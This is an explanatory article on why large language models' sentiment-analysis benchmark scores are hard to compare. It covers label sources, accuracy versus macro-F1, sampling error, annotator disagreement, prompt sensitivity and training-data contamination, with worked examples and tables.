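# Why benchmark scores for sentiment analysis with large language models are hard to compare

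## How a language model is tested on sentiment

Sentiment analysis uses computers to identify the attitude a text expresses. Companies use it on product reviews and customer complaints, investors on financial news, and social scientists on social media posts. Its most common form is sentiment classification, in which a program assigns each text one label from a fixed set, usually positive, neutral or negative. The label gives the text's polarity, which is the direction of the attitude regardless of its strength. A program can classify the attitude of a whole document, of a single sentence, or toward one aspect of a product. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last case, a reviewer who likes a camera but dislikes its battery life.

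For a long time, people had to train a sentiment classifier on thousands of labelled examples to get good results. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can classify sentiment from a written instruction. Buyers and researchers often choose between these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are collections of texts that people have already labelled. The label a benchmark counts as correct for a text is called the reference label.

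### One sentence through a test

Some texts are easy to label, such as "Oh, and more entertaining, too", a positive line from a film review. Others have to be read from a particular point of view. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) labels sentences as an investor would read them. It treats "Profit fell by 33% from the third quarter" as negative but "Profit of the accounting period was EUR 0.3 mn" as neutral, even though neither contains an emotional word.

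A film critic's remark is a better test: "When it comes out on video, then it's the perfect cure for insomnia." Its only openly approving word is "perfect", but its reference label is "very negative", the lowest of five labels that run up to "very positive".

To test whether a model labels the sentiment of a sentence correctly, a researcher first writes a prompt. The prompt in *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) names the task, lists the five permitted labels and adds "Return label only without any other text." The sentence follows, then the word "Label" and a colon, which the model has to continue. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero.

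The model might answer only "very negative", or it might write a full sentence that includes a reason, so a program has to reduce the answer to a label. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, search the answer for the longest label first, because a search for "negative" would also match "very negative". They also try asking for the answer in JSON, a structured format that software reads easily. A stricter method is constrained decoding, in which the software blocks, at each step, every word or word fragment that could not continue one of the permitted labels, so the model cannot give an answer outside the list.

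Without that constraint, some answers are unusable, and testers usually mark them as wrong. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali sentences, the language models gave no label or answered "don't know" on 0.6% to 3.3% of the test sentences, and all of these counted as errors. How testers count such answers can change a published score. Companies released several decision models in September and October 2026, and these need no extraction step. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models that take a question with a closed list of options and return a probability for each option.

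The last step is to compare the extracted label with the correct one as strings. If the correct label is "very negative", the model scores one for that answer and zero for any other, so "negative" earns no more than "very positive". In the two-label version of the same dataset, "negative" would have been correct. This is one reason the number of labels affects scores so much. On sentences from the same collection of film reviews, Zhang and colleagues found that the May 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 93.6% with two labels and 48.0% with five.

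### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned use

The test just described is zero-shot, meaning the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt also contains a handful of texts with their reference labels, typically the same number for each class. These examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only the answer to that prompt.

A fine-tuned encoder is a smaller model, such as BERT (published by Google in 2018), whose weights a developer has changed by training it further on labelled examples of the task. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) uses two typical examples, BERT itself and a compressed version called DistilBERT, both trained on film-review sentences. Each returns probabilities for positive and negative, so there is no free text to interpret. Piccolo and colleagues point out that an encoder has an advantage when its training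 examples come from the same dataset as the test, because it has already been trained on texts from that source, labelled under the same guidelines. It can learn the annotators' labelling habits as well as the task.

The best of the three uses varies by dataset. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compares all three on a three-label test in a language with few digital resources. On macro-F1, a score out of 100 defined below, GPT-5 reached 56.8 zero-shot and 62.2 few-shot, while the best fine-tuned encoder reached 53.6. Gemini 3 barely improved with examples, from 57.1 to 57.2. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that examples lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on a sample of tweets, from 69.4% with none to 62.7% with ten per class. On five-label film reviews, ChatGPT labelled 48.0% correctly, well below the 56.8% for T5, a much smaller model they had fine-tuned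 on the full training set.

More recent zero-shot systems have closed much of the gap with fine-tuned models. On emotion labels (joy, sadness, anger and fear), the three best systems that Piccolo and colleagues tested scored about one point lower on average than an encoder fine-tuned on the target dataset. On individual datasets, either approach won by as much as 22 points, so the average doesn't reliably predict the result on any one dataset.

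### Where the reference labels come from

The easiest labels to collect are those supplied by the texts' own writers. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the IMDB dataset of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Reviews that give the film four points or fewer out of ten count as negative, those that give seven or more count as positive, and the dataset leaves out everything between. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built far larger sets in the same way from Yelp and Amazon star ratings. In an early version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), they explain that they dropped three-star Amazon reviews because some were not clearly positive or negative.

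Descriptions of the two-label Yelp dataset differ. The 2015 paper describes three and four stars as positive, whereas *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer encoder* (2021) describes four and five stars as positive. Whether a test includes lukewarm reviews makes a real difference to how hard it is. The best system that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun tried got 4.4% of the two-label Yelp reviews wrong, and the best on the five-star version, which leaves out no rating, got 38% wrong.

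A rating records what the writer thought of the film or restaurant, but the text may not show that opinion. One IMDB review that Zhang and colleagues reproduce is mostly a plot summary of a television episode, followed by "My vote is eight." That rating makes the review positive under the IMDB rule. Some other labels in the IMDB and Amazon sets are wrong, as Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

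The labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank come from readers. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) started from 10,662 film-review excerpts, half labeled positive and half negative according to the critic's overall verdict. They split the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and those into 215,154 phrases, and paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge each phrase. The workers saw the phrases in random order, so that the surrounding text would not sway them, and rated each one on a slider with 25 positions. Most of them stopped at one of five marks, so Socher and colleagues reduced the scale to five classes. That version is now known as SST-5. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences and merges the rest into positive and negative.

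No sentences were neutral according to the critics' verdicts, but readers judged about a fifth of the same material to be neutral. The two kinds of label measure different things, so a model can score well on one and worse on the other even though its understanding of the language is the same.

Tweets became part of the standard sentiment tests through SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams work on shared data. For its 2017 sentiment task, human annotators labelled tweets as positive, neutral or negative. TweetEval, a collection of tweet-classification tests from 2020, includes that data and keeps the neutral class.

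For the Financial PhraseBank, Malo and colleagues took sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki and had 16 people with a background in finance label them. Thirteen of these annotators were master's students at a business school. Each sentence received between five and eight labels, and the majority label was used. The annotators judged whether the news might move the share price up, down or not at all, so an emotional sentence with no economic relevance counted as neutral. On a subset of 150 sentences that all 16 labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 74.9% of the time on average. They hardly ever confused positive with negative. Most disagreements were between positive and neutral, where the annotators had to distinguish good news from what Malo and colleagues call "company glitter".

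| Dataset | Year | Who decided the label | Labels | Training texts | Validation texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2011 | The reviewer, by rating | 2 | 25,000 | none | 25,000 |
| SST-5 | 2013 | Three crowd workers | 5 | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| SST-2 | 2013 | Three crowd workers | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 2013 | Five to eight specialists | 3 | about 5,000 in all | no official split | no official split |
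| Yelp polarity | 2015 | The reviewer, by stars | 2 | 560,000 | none | 38,000 |
| Amazon polarity | 2015 | The reviewer, by stars | 2 | 3,600,000 | none | 400,000 |
| SemEval-2017 tweets, as in TweetEval | 2017 | Annotators | 3 | 45,615 | 2,000 | 12,284 |

Validation texts are meant for adjusting a system before the final test. Researchers often use SST-2's validation texts as the test itself, because many of them get the dataset through GLUE, a 2018 benchmark collection that keeps the labels of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences private.

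### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the reference label. It is easy to understand, and *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, reports it because it is still the usual headline figure. Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the others.

Suppose a test set contains 100 tweets, of which 70 are neutral, 20 positive and 10 negative. Model A labels every tweet neutral, so its accuracy is 0.70. Model B correctly labels 45 of the neutral tweets, 16 of the positive and 8 of the negative. It mislabels 13 neutral tweets as positive and 12 as negative, and its other six errors are positive or negative tweets labeled neutral. Its accuracy is 0.69, slightly lower than Model A's, even though Model A gives every tweet the same label regardless of its content.

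The F1 score measures performance on a single class. It combines precision, the share of texts the model assigns to the class that belong there, with recall, the share of texts belonging to the class that the model assigns to it. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Model B labels 29 tweets positive, 16 of them correctly, so its precision is 16/29, or 0.55. There are 20 positive tweets, so its recall is 16/20, or 0.80. Its F1 score for the positive class is therefore 0.65. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes.

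| | F1, neutral | F1, positive | F1, negative | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, so a class of ten negative tweets counts as much as a class of seventy neutral ones. *BTZSC* uses macro-F1 as its main measure for this reason. The choice of measure matters little when the classes are balanced, as in the SST-2 validation set. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports 428 sentences in one class of that set and 444 in the other.

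Model A is invented, but real models have done worse than a constant guess. On the tweets that Zhang and colleagues sampled, always choosing the most common label in the training data was 45.4% accurate, while Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, was 43.6% accurate.

### How far chance can move a score

A test set is a sample of the texts that could have been collected, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95% accuracy on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, this is 0.74 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far, 1.4 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. For the same accuracy on the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB, the interval would be only about 0.3 points either way.

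To save money, researchers often test on only some of a benchmark's texts. Zhang and colleagues drew at most 500 from each test set. On SST-2, ChatGPT scored 93.6% and the fine-tuned T5 scored 93.2%, a difference of two sentences. Each score has a margin of error of about two points.

Two models tested on the same texts tend to get the same ones wrong, and a paired comparison takes this into account. Only the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If there are d of these in a test of n texts, the standard error of the difference is about √d/n when the two scores are close. With 30 such texts among the 872, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.2 points either way. Treating the scores as if they came from separate samples would widen it to about 2 points either way.

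The uncertainty in macro-F1 has no formula this simple, so researchers commonly estimate it by resampling the test items many times and recomputing the score. Macro-F1 is also more sensitive than accuracy to errors in a small class. If Model B had labeled one more negative tweet as neutral, its accuracy would have fallen by one point and its macro-F1 by almost two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest three-label score in *NEPSEE*, 0.019 of macro-F1 above a fine-tuned encoder, but the interval for that lead ran from −0.015 to 0.051, so the result does not establish which is better. Even with ten datasets, Piccolo and colleagues could not rule out that their best zero-shot systems trail fine-tuned encoders by four or five points.

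### Measuring agreement between annotators

People who label texts sometimes agree by chance, and this happens more often when one label is very common. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers. It is calculated as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of texts on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

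Suppose two annotators label 100 tweets. The first uses neutral 70 times, positive 20 times and negative 10 times; the second uses them 51, 29 and 20 times. They agree on 69 tweets. By chance they would both choose neutral on 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.357 of the tweets, both positive on 0.20 × 0.29 = 0.058, and both negative on 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, for a total of 0.435. Kappa is (0.69 − 0.435)/(1 − 0.435), or 0.45. The reference labels have the same counts as the first annotator, and Model B has the same counts as the second. Model A agrees with the reference labels on 70 tweets, but it labels every tweet neutral, so chance agreement is also 0.70 and its kappa is zero.

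Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. Different people can label different texts, but each text must have the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing, and it can count a disagreement between "positive" and "very positive" as smaller than one between "positive" and "negative".

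## Six views of what a sentiment score shows

Researchers disagree about what a score such as 95% on SST-2 shows. Some think the model's real accuracy is lower, some think it is higher, and some think there is no single real accuracy. Most argue about language tests in general rather than sentiment analysis alone, and some of their evidence comes from other tasks.

### Scores that are too high or too low

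A benchmark is supposed to show how a model handles texts it was not trained on. But developers collect training data from the web in bulk, and the best-known sentiment tests have been on the web for more than ten years. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, argue that training on web data can raise a model's score even if the data did not include the test items. If the data contained other labelled examples of the same task, the model has already been trained on that task, so the test isn't zero-shot even when the prompt contains no examples. They call this task contamination. They found that models did better than guessing the same label every time far more often on datasets released before the models' training data was collected than on datasets released afterwards. They found no link between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of fine-tuned models on it, which is evidence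 against the explanation that newer datasets are harder.

*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of exposure, which it compares to ways a student might learn about an exam in advance. The student may have seen the questions in different words, or know something about the exam, such as that most of the answers are option C. Worse, the student may have the actual questions, or both the questions and the answers. For a sentiment test, the equivalents might be similar film reviews, a research paper describing the dataset, the test sentences alone, and the test sentences with their labels. A developer who searches the training data only for exact copies of test items will miss the first two levels.

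Xu and colleagues combine the signs of exposure at all four levels into a factor between 0 and 1, then multiply the model's accuracy by one minus that factor. An accuracy of 90% with a factor of 0.2 becomes 72%. They present the result as a score adjusted for the risk of contamination and say that it is not the model's true accuracy.

Other researchers think that scores are too low, because some reference labels are wrong. A model that reads a mislabelled text correctly loses a point, so on a test with 4% wrong labels, a perfect model would score 96%. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that many apparent mistakes by language models are really mistakes in the labels. As demand for data grew, dataset builders turned from experts to crowd workers, who were cheaper and faster but less accurate. Language models have since become good enough that when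 a model confidently disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong. Nahum and colleagues had experts relabel disputed items in tests of factual consistency, and the language models' scores rose.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, using data that include Amazon reviews. They found that wrong labels in a test set make a model's measured performance lower than its true performance. Correcting labels sometimes lowers the reported score, but the new score is still closer to the true one.

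### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Calling a label wrong assumes that the text has a right one. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this assumption for questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" but not for many judgements about language. Plank separates errors, such as slips of attention, from human label variation, in which careful people choose different labels and none is mistaken. They may differ because the text is ambiguous, the reader is unsure, or two answers are both reasonable.

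A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators. Suppose six of ten annotators call a tweet neutral and four call it positive. The reference label is then "neutral", so a model that answers "positive" gets no credit, just like a model that answers "negative", which no annotator chose. Plank calls scoring against one label "severely flawed" for many tasks. Plank thinks dataset builders should publish every annotator's label so that testers can also compare a model's probabilities with the soft label, which here is 60% neutral and 40% positive.

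*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell, Plank and colleagues, 2021) lists sentiment analysis among the tasks that researchers wrongly score against a single truth. People bring different outlooks to a text even when they follow the same instructions, and one person may label the same text differently on another day. Basile and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers have long accepted that a sentence can have several correct translations. They see a milder form of the same problem in tasks that ask for an interpretation. They also oppose removing disputed texts from datasets, because scores would probably go up but the test would no longer show how hard the task is. The subtitle of *Position* (2026) extends the claim to every dataset, calling each ground truth "a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth".

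Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, object that even a flawless benchmark covers only certain texts, labelled by certain people, and that a researcher's own material is usually different. A sociologist studying the tone of parliamentary speeches, for example, learns little from a score on film reviews. Stoltz and colleagues also doubt that there is a general ability for benchmarks to measure. They discuss a test of moral judgement built from Reddit posts and the opinions of a few crowd workers, and ask, "moral according to whom?" They also distrust published comparisons, because the people who run them often choose both the competing models and the benchmarks to report.

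Stoltz and colleagues propose that researchers label part of their own collection by hand and test the model on that. They welcome efforts to improve benchmarks, such as error bars and regularly renewed test items, but they think researchers will still have to do this however much benchmarks improve. They recommend starting with small models whose weights anyone can download. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, and a researcher's earlier validation then no longer applies.

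### Scores from a single run

The margins of error in the previous section cover only the choice of texts. The wording of the prompt and the randomness in a model's answers can also change a score, and testers commonly use one prompt per task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tried many paraphrases of the same instruction and found that both the scores and the order of the models changed, sometimes when only one word differed. They conclude that a test with one instruction shows very little about how good a model is, or even about which of two models is better. They suggest this may be one reason why some models seem less accurate in practice than in formal tests.

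Mizrahi and colleagues want testers to use many paraphrases of a prompt and combine the results according to the purpose of the test. Someone developing a general model may care about its average over all the wordings, while someone building one product can search for the best wording and so needs to know only how well each model does with its best prompt.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, apply the argument to sentiment and add that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For example, given "Oh great, another rainy day!", GPT-4 might take "great" literally in one run and detect sarcasm in the next. They also asked a model to label reviews and then, in a separate prompt, to give each a number from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Some reviews it labelled negative received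 fairly high numbers.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues regard this variation as systematic. They trace it to the ambiguity of language, gaps in the training data and randomness in how models generate text, among other causes. They are most concerned about it in uses such as automated trading, where a decision may depend on the label of one headline. A good average score over thousands of headlines doesn't help if that label changes from run to run.

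### The case for ordinary scores

Many people use benchmark scores without taking any of these precautions, and they have a reasonable defence. No single author makes the full argument, which combines separate findings, some from researchers who would probably reject its conclusion.

One defence of sentiment scores is that most people use them to choose between models, so they need only the correct ranking. An error that lowers every model's score by about the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

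Contamination may also do less harm than it seems. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that a model can forget test items it has seen if it trains for long enough on other text. They argue that many recent models train on enough text for this to happen, and so reject the assumption that a little contamination always invalidates a test.

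Studies of wrong labels provide similar evidence. Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of well-known image tests and found that the models kept their overall ranking. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of programs, reports that deliberately corrupting labels changed every model's score by nearly the same proportion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, adding errors at the rate found in the annotations hardly changed the order of the models.

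Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent effect of rewording a prompt comes from the scoring method. A new prompt can change the form of a correct answer so that the scoring program no longer counts it as correct. When they had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, the scores and rankings varied much less between prompts.

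None of these findings comes from a sentiment test, and some hold only under certain conditions. Bordt and colleagues also found that contamination raises scores considerably when a model trains on less text relative to its size. Northcutt and colleagues warn that rankings could change if wrong labels were only somewhat more common. Still, a defender of ordinary scores can ask the critics to show that their corrections would change how models rank on a sentiment test.

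### Which views can be true together

Contamination raises scores and wrong labels lower them, so the two errors can cancel out when they affect the same dataset. Suppose a model classifies 90% of new reviews correctly and is tested on 1,000 reviews with two possible labels, where 50 reviews are labelled wrongly. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, it will match about 860 of the reference labels. If it has also memorised 40 reference labels that it would otherwise have failed to match, its score rises to 90%. This equals its accuracy on new reviews only because the two errors happen to be the same size.

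Nahum and colleagues note that a model that has memorised a dataset is likely to repeat the dataset's label errors. It gains points for wrong answers on those texts, so correcting the labels would lower its score.

Human label variation is harder to reconcile with the complaints that scores are too high or too low, because a score can only be too high or too low relative to a correct one. The tweet that divided ten readers six to four has no correct label from which to calculate that score. Northcutt and colleagues treated a label as wrong if fewer than three of five new readers agreed with it, so their method can count a label as an error when readers are simply divided. Basile and colleagues would keep that disagreement as information about the text. Plank accepts that both errors and variation occur, but considers telling them apart an unsolved problem. Contamination is possible even when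 a text has no single correct label, because a model can still memorise the majority's label.

Testing on one's own texts is compatible with all of these criticisms. Stoltz and colleagues themselves cite leaked tests and faulty labels as reasons to distrust benchmarks. A private sample avoids most contamination, but the people who label it can still make mistakes or disagree, and a single run on it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. Averaging a hundred runs on a leaked test gives a steady score that is still too high.

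The most direct conflicts are over rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues scored some of their tests by exact string matching, which they considered strict but fair, while Hua and colleagues blame such rigid scoring for much of the variation. Nahum and colleagues saw the order of models change after correcting labels, but Northcutt and colleagues did not. What people need from a score also depends on their purpose. A buyer choosing between two models needs the right order, while a company reporting what share of its customers are unhappy needs to know how often, and in which direction, the model is wrong.

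| View | Predicted error in an ordinary score | Factual question on which it depends | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have seen the tests | Too high, especially on old public datasets | Did test items or similar labelled examples reach the training data, and do they still help the model? | Models do equally well on new texts of the same kind and difficulty |
| Some reference labels are wrong | Too low, unless the model has learned the errors | How many labels would careful readers reject, and does the model read those texts correctly? | Careful re-labelling finds few errors, or scores stay the same after correction |
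| Many texts have no single correct label | Neither too high nor too low; the score measures agreement with the majority | Do careful readers still disagree when they have clear instructions and enough time? | Nearly all the disagreement disappears under those conditions |
| A score holds only for the texts tested | Unknown in size and direction on other texts | How much do scores and rankings change from one kind of text to another? | Benchmark scores reliably predict results on users' own hand-labelled texts |
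| One run with one prompt is not a measurement | Too high or too low by an unknown amount | How much do answers change between runs and between wordings? | Scores and rankings barely change across many runs and wordings |
| Ordinary scores are usable for most purposes | Too small, or too similar across models, to change a choice | Do the other errors affect competing models about equally? | Correcting one of those errors changes which model comes first on sentiment tests |

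## Have language models seen the sentiment test sets?

Many language models have probably trained on texts from the older sentiment tests, because the reviews in those tests were on public web pages first. It is much harder to establish whether a particular model also learned the reference labels. The best-documented cases are models that developers deliberately trained on sentiment datasets. For commercial models with secret training data, researchers have only indirect tests, and the results often conflict.

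### Text, labels, task and discussion

Training data can contain a test item's text alone, the text with its label, other labelled examples of the task, or only discussion of the dataset. The text alone doesn't supply the answer, and Li and Flanigan point out that a model may be able to reproduce a test sentence word for word without having trained on its label.

The labels in the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon benchmarks come from ratings that usually appeared beside the reviews on the original web pages. A model could therefore learn a test review's label from a copy of the web page, even if the developer had deleted every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

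The film-review sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the SemEval tweets and the news sentences in the Financial PhraseBank were also public, but annotators added the labels later. A model could have learned those labels only from a copy of the dataset or from text that quoted it.

Web pages also supply other examples of the task. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that models learn some tasks from web text. For example, a page of trivia questions with their answers is training data for question answering. By the same reasoning, a page of product reviews with star ratings is training data for sentiment classification. A general model trained on the web has therefore probably been trained on some examples of the task.

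Researchers can expose a test set to language models by trying it on them. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, note that OpenAI trains on some user conversations, which may include versions of benchmark items. Li and Flanigan suspect that this happened with a dataset of statements by US central bankers. Its creators had tried it on OpenAI's models before publishing it, and later models did notably well on it.

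### Sentiment datasets in instruction tuning

After training a model on general text, developers often train it further on existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. This step is called instruction tuning, and its datasets often include sentiment tests.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN by tuning a Google model with 137 billion parameters on 62 public datasets. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups, one of them sentiment analysis, and used at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, including some that reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review.

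To test FLAN on one group of tasks, Wei and colleagues tuned a separate version without any of the datasets in that group. Their zero-shot sentiment scores therefore come from a model that saw no sentiment examples during instruction tuning. The versions they built to test other tasks did train on sentiment data, so a zero-shot sentiment score from one of those would measure performance on a type of task it had already been tuned on.

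Webson and colleagues included sentiment analysis among the tasks they used to train T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. The training data included IMDB and a set of app reviews but not the Financial PhraseBank, according to the lists in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022). It also included Rotten Tomatoes, the collection of film-review excerpts from which Socher and colleagues built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The two datasets divide the excerpts into training and test items differently, so T0 very likely trained on sentences that the treebank uses for testing. T0 learned the critics' verdicts as labels, and these usually match the treebank's labels, which came from readers, when the readers' labels are not neutral.

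OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, was trained on IMDB and the Stanford treebank. *The language of prompting* (2023) therefore treats the model's results on those two datasets as supervised, even when the prompt contains no examples.

Developers normally tune on one split of a dataset, the training split, and test on a different one. *The Flan Collection* (2023), for instance, uses validation splits to test a model on question-answering and inference datasets it was tuned on. Validation labels can still influence a model. Webson and colleagues saved T0 at several points in training and kept the version that scored best on the validation splits of its training datasets. If a developer did this with SST-2, whose validation split often serves as the test set, the test labels would help choose the model.

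A language model tuned on a dataset's training split has the same advantage as a fine-tuned encoder, even when the tuning data excludes the test items. If a table lists such a model as zero-shot beside one without that training, their scores are not directly comparable.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for exact or near copies of the test items, then read the matches to see whether they include the labels. But developers rarely publish this data. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed the full training corpus for any of them.

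Li and Flanigan could search only the small instruction-tuning sets of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. They searched for the phrase "classify the sentiment", read the results by hand, and found eight examples of the SST-2 task in Alpaca's data and none in Vicuna's. The search would have missed an example that asked "Is this review positive?" For NewsMTSC, a 2021 dataset on sentiment in political news, they knew of no typical phrase to search for, so they could not count examples.

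Li and Flanigan also asked models to write out training examples for each task. Three of the five OpenAI models produced examples for SST-2. Alpaca produced none, although its tuning data contained eight. Vicuna produced examples for NewsMTSC, although the search had found none. Each method therefore missed exposure that the other detected. A positive result also doesn't prove exposure, because the examples did not have to match real ones, and a capable model can invent a plausible sentence and label it.

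### Asking a model to finish a review

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023, *Time Travel in LLMs*) designed a test for whether a model has trained on a dataset when its training data is secret. They give the model the beginning of a dataset item and its label, name the dataset and the split, and ask it to complete the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. They then repeat the request without naming the dataset. If the model has trained on the dataset, seeing the dataset's name should help it recall the original wording.

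Two metrics compare the completions made with and without the dataset's name to the true ending. ROUGE-L measures how many words the texts share in the same order, and BLEURT estimates how similar they are in meaning. Under the first rule, a split counts as contaminated if naming the dataset raises the average similarity by a statistically significant amount. Under the second, a split counts as contaminated if GPT-4 finds one exact match or two near matches among the completions made with the dataset's name.

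Golchin and Surdeanu applied this to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using ten items from each split. Two experts also read the completions and applied the second rule themselves. The results for the two sentiment datasets are below, with an asterisk marking each significant rise.

| Model | Split | ROUGE-L without and with the name | BLEURT without and with the name | Experts' verdict |
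|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | IMDB training | 0.14, 0.24* | 0.43, 0.48 | Contaminated |
| GPT-4 | IMDB test | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.43, 0.42 | Not contaminated |
| GPT-4 | Yelp training | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.43, 0.41 | Not contaminated |
| GPT-4 | Yelp test | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.41, 0.38 | Not contaminated |
| GPT-3.5 | IMDB training | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.39 | Not contaminated |
| GPT-3.5 | IMDB test | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.45, 0.43 | Not contaminated |
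| GPT-3.5 | Yelp training | 0.13, 0.16* | 0.45, 0.42 | Not contaminated |
| GPT-3.5 | Yelp test | 0.11, 0.14* | 0.42, 0.40 | Not contaminated |

The two similarity measures disagree on three of the eight rows. BLEURT missed the one split in which the experts saw an exact match, and ROUGE-L flagged two in which they saw no match. When used as a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on all eight rows and on 27 of 28 across the study's seven datasets. But the experts judged the same completions by the same rule, so this agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match but is little evidence of whether the training data contained the reviews.

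To check whether exact reproduction indicates that a model has seen a text, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on items from three other datasets. The model then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly. Exact reproduction is therefore good evidence that a model has seen a text, but not that it has seen the label, because the prompt supplies the label.

The conclusion that GPT-4 had not seen the IMDB test reviews is much weaker. If the model could recite one test review in ten, a random sample of ten reviews would miss all of those it could recite 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and 60% of the time if it could recite one in twenty.

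### Comparing older and newer datasets

A model can't have trained on a dataset that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. Li and Flanigan used this fact to look for exposure without access to the training data. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 pairs and newer in the other 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The sentiment tests were SST-2, from 2013, and two versions of NewsMTSC, in which the model identifies the attitude toward a particular person or group in a news article.

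Li and Flanigan found that models beat this baseline more often on the older datasets. They then set aside the newer datasets for which a model could write out examples of the task. In the remaining 51 pairs of models and datasets, a model clearly beat the baseline only once. This was on one version of the sentiment test NewsMTSC, where davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model, scored 50.4% zero-shot against a baseline of 39.7%.

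The comparison does not separate exposure from difficulty. SST-2 has two labels for sentences from film reviews, while NewsMTSC has three labels for sentiment toward a particular target in political news. A model with no exposure to either would probably find SST-2 easier. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be hard for language models, and their check with fine-tuned models showed no rise in difficulty over time. But fine-tuned models learn from labelled examples, and an unusual labelling rule may be easy to learn that way yet hard to follow from a short instruction. Newer texts may also differ in subject and vocabulary, which can lower scores on them even if no test set was contaminated.

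A model can also score low because it doesn't answer with one of the permitted labels. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 0.3% on SST-2 zero-shot and 91.7% with examples in the prompt. SST-2 has two balanced labels, so choosing between them at random would score about 50%, and the model was almost certainly not returning either one. Its training data ran to October 2019, six years after SST-2 came out, so the failure can't be explained by the test set being too new for the model to have seen. Several open models scored under 5% on NewsMTSC zero-shot, probably because they also didn't return permitted labels. In a count of how often models beat the baseline, such failures look like a lack of ability on new data.

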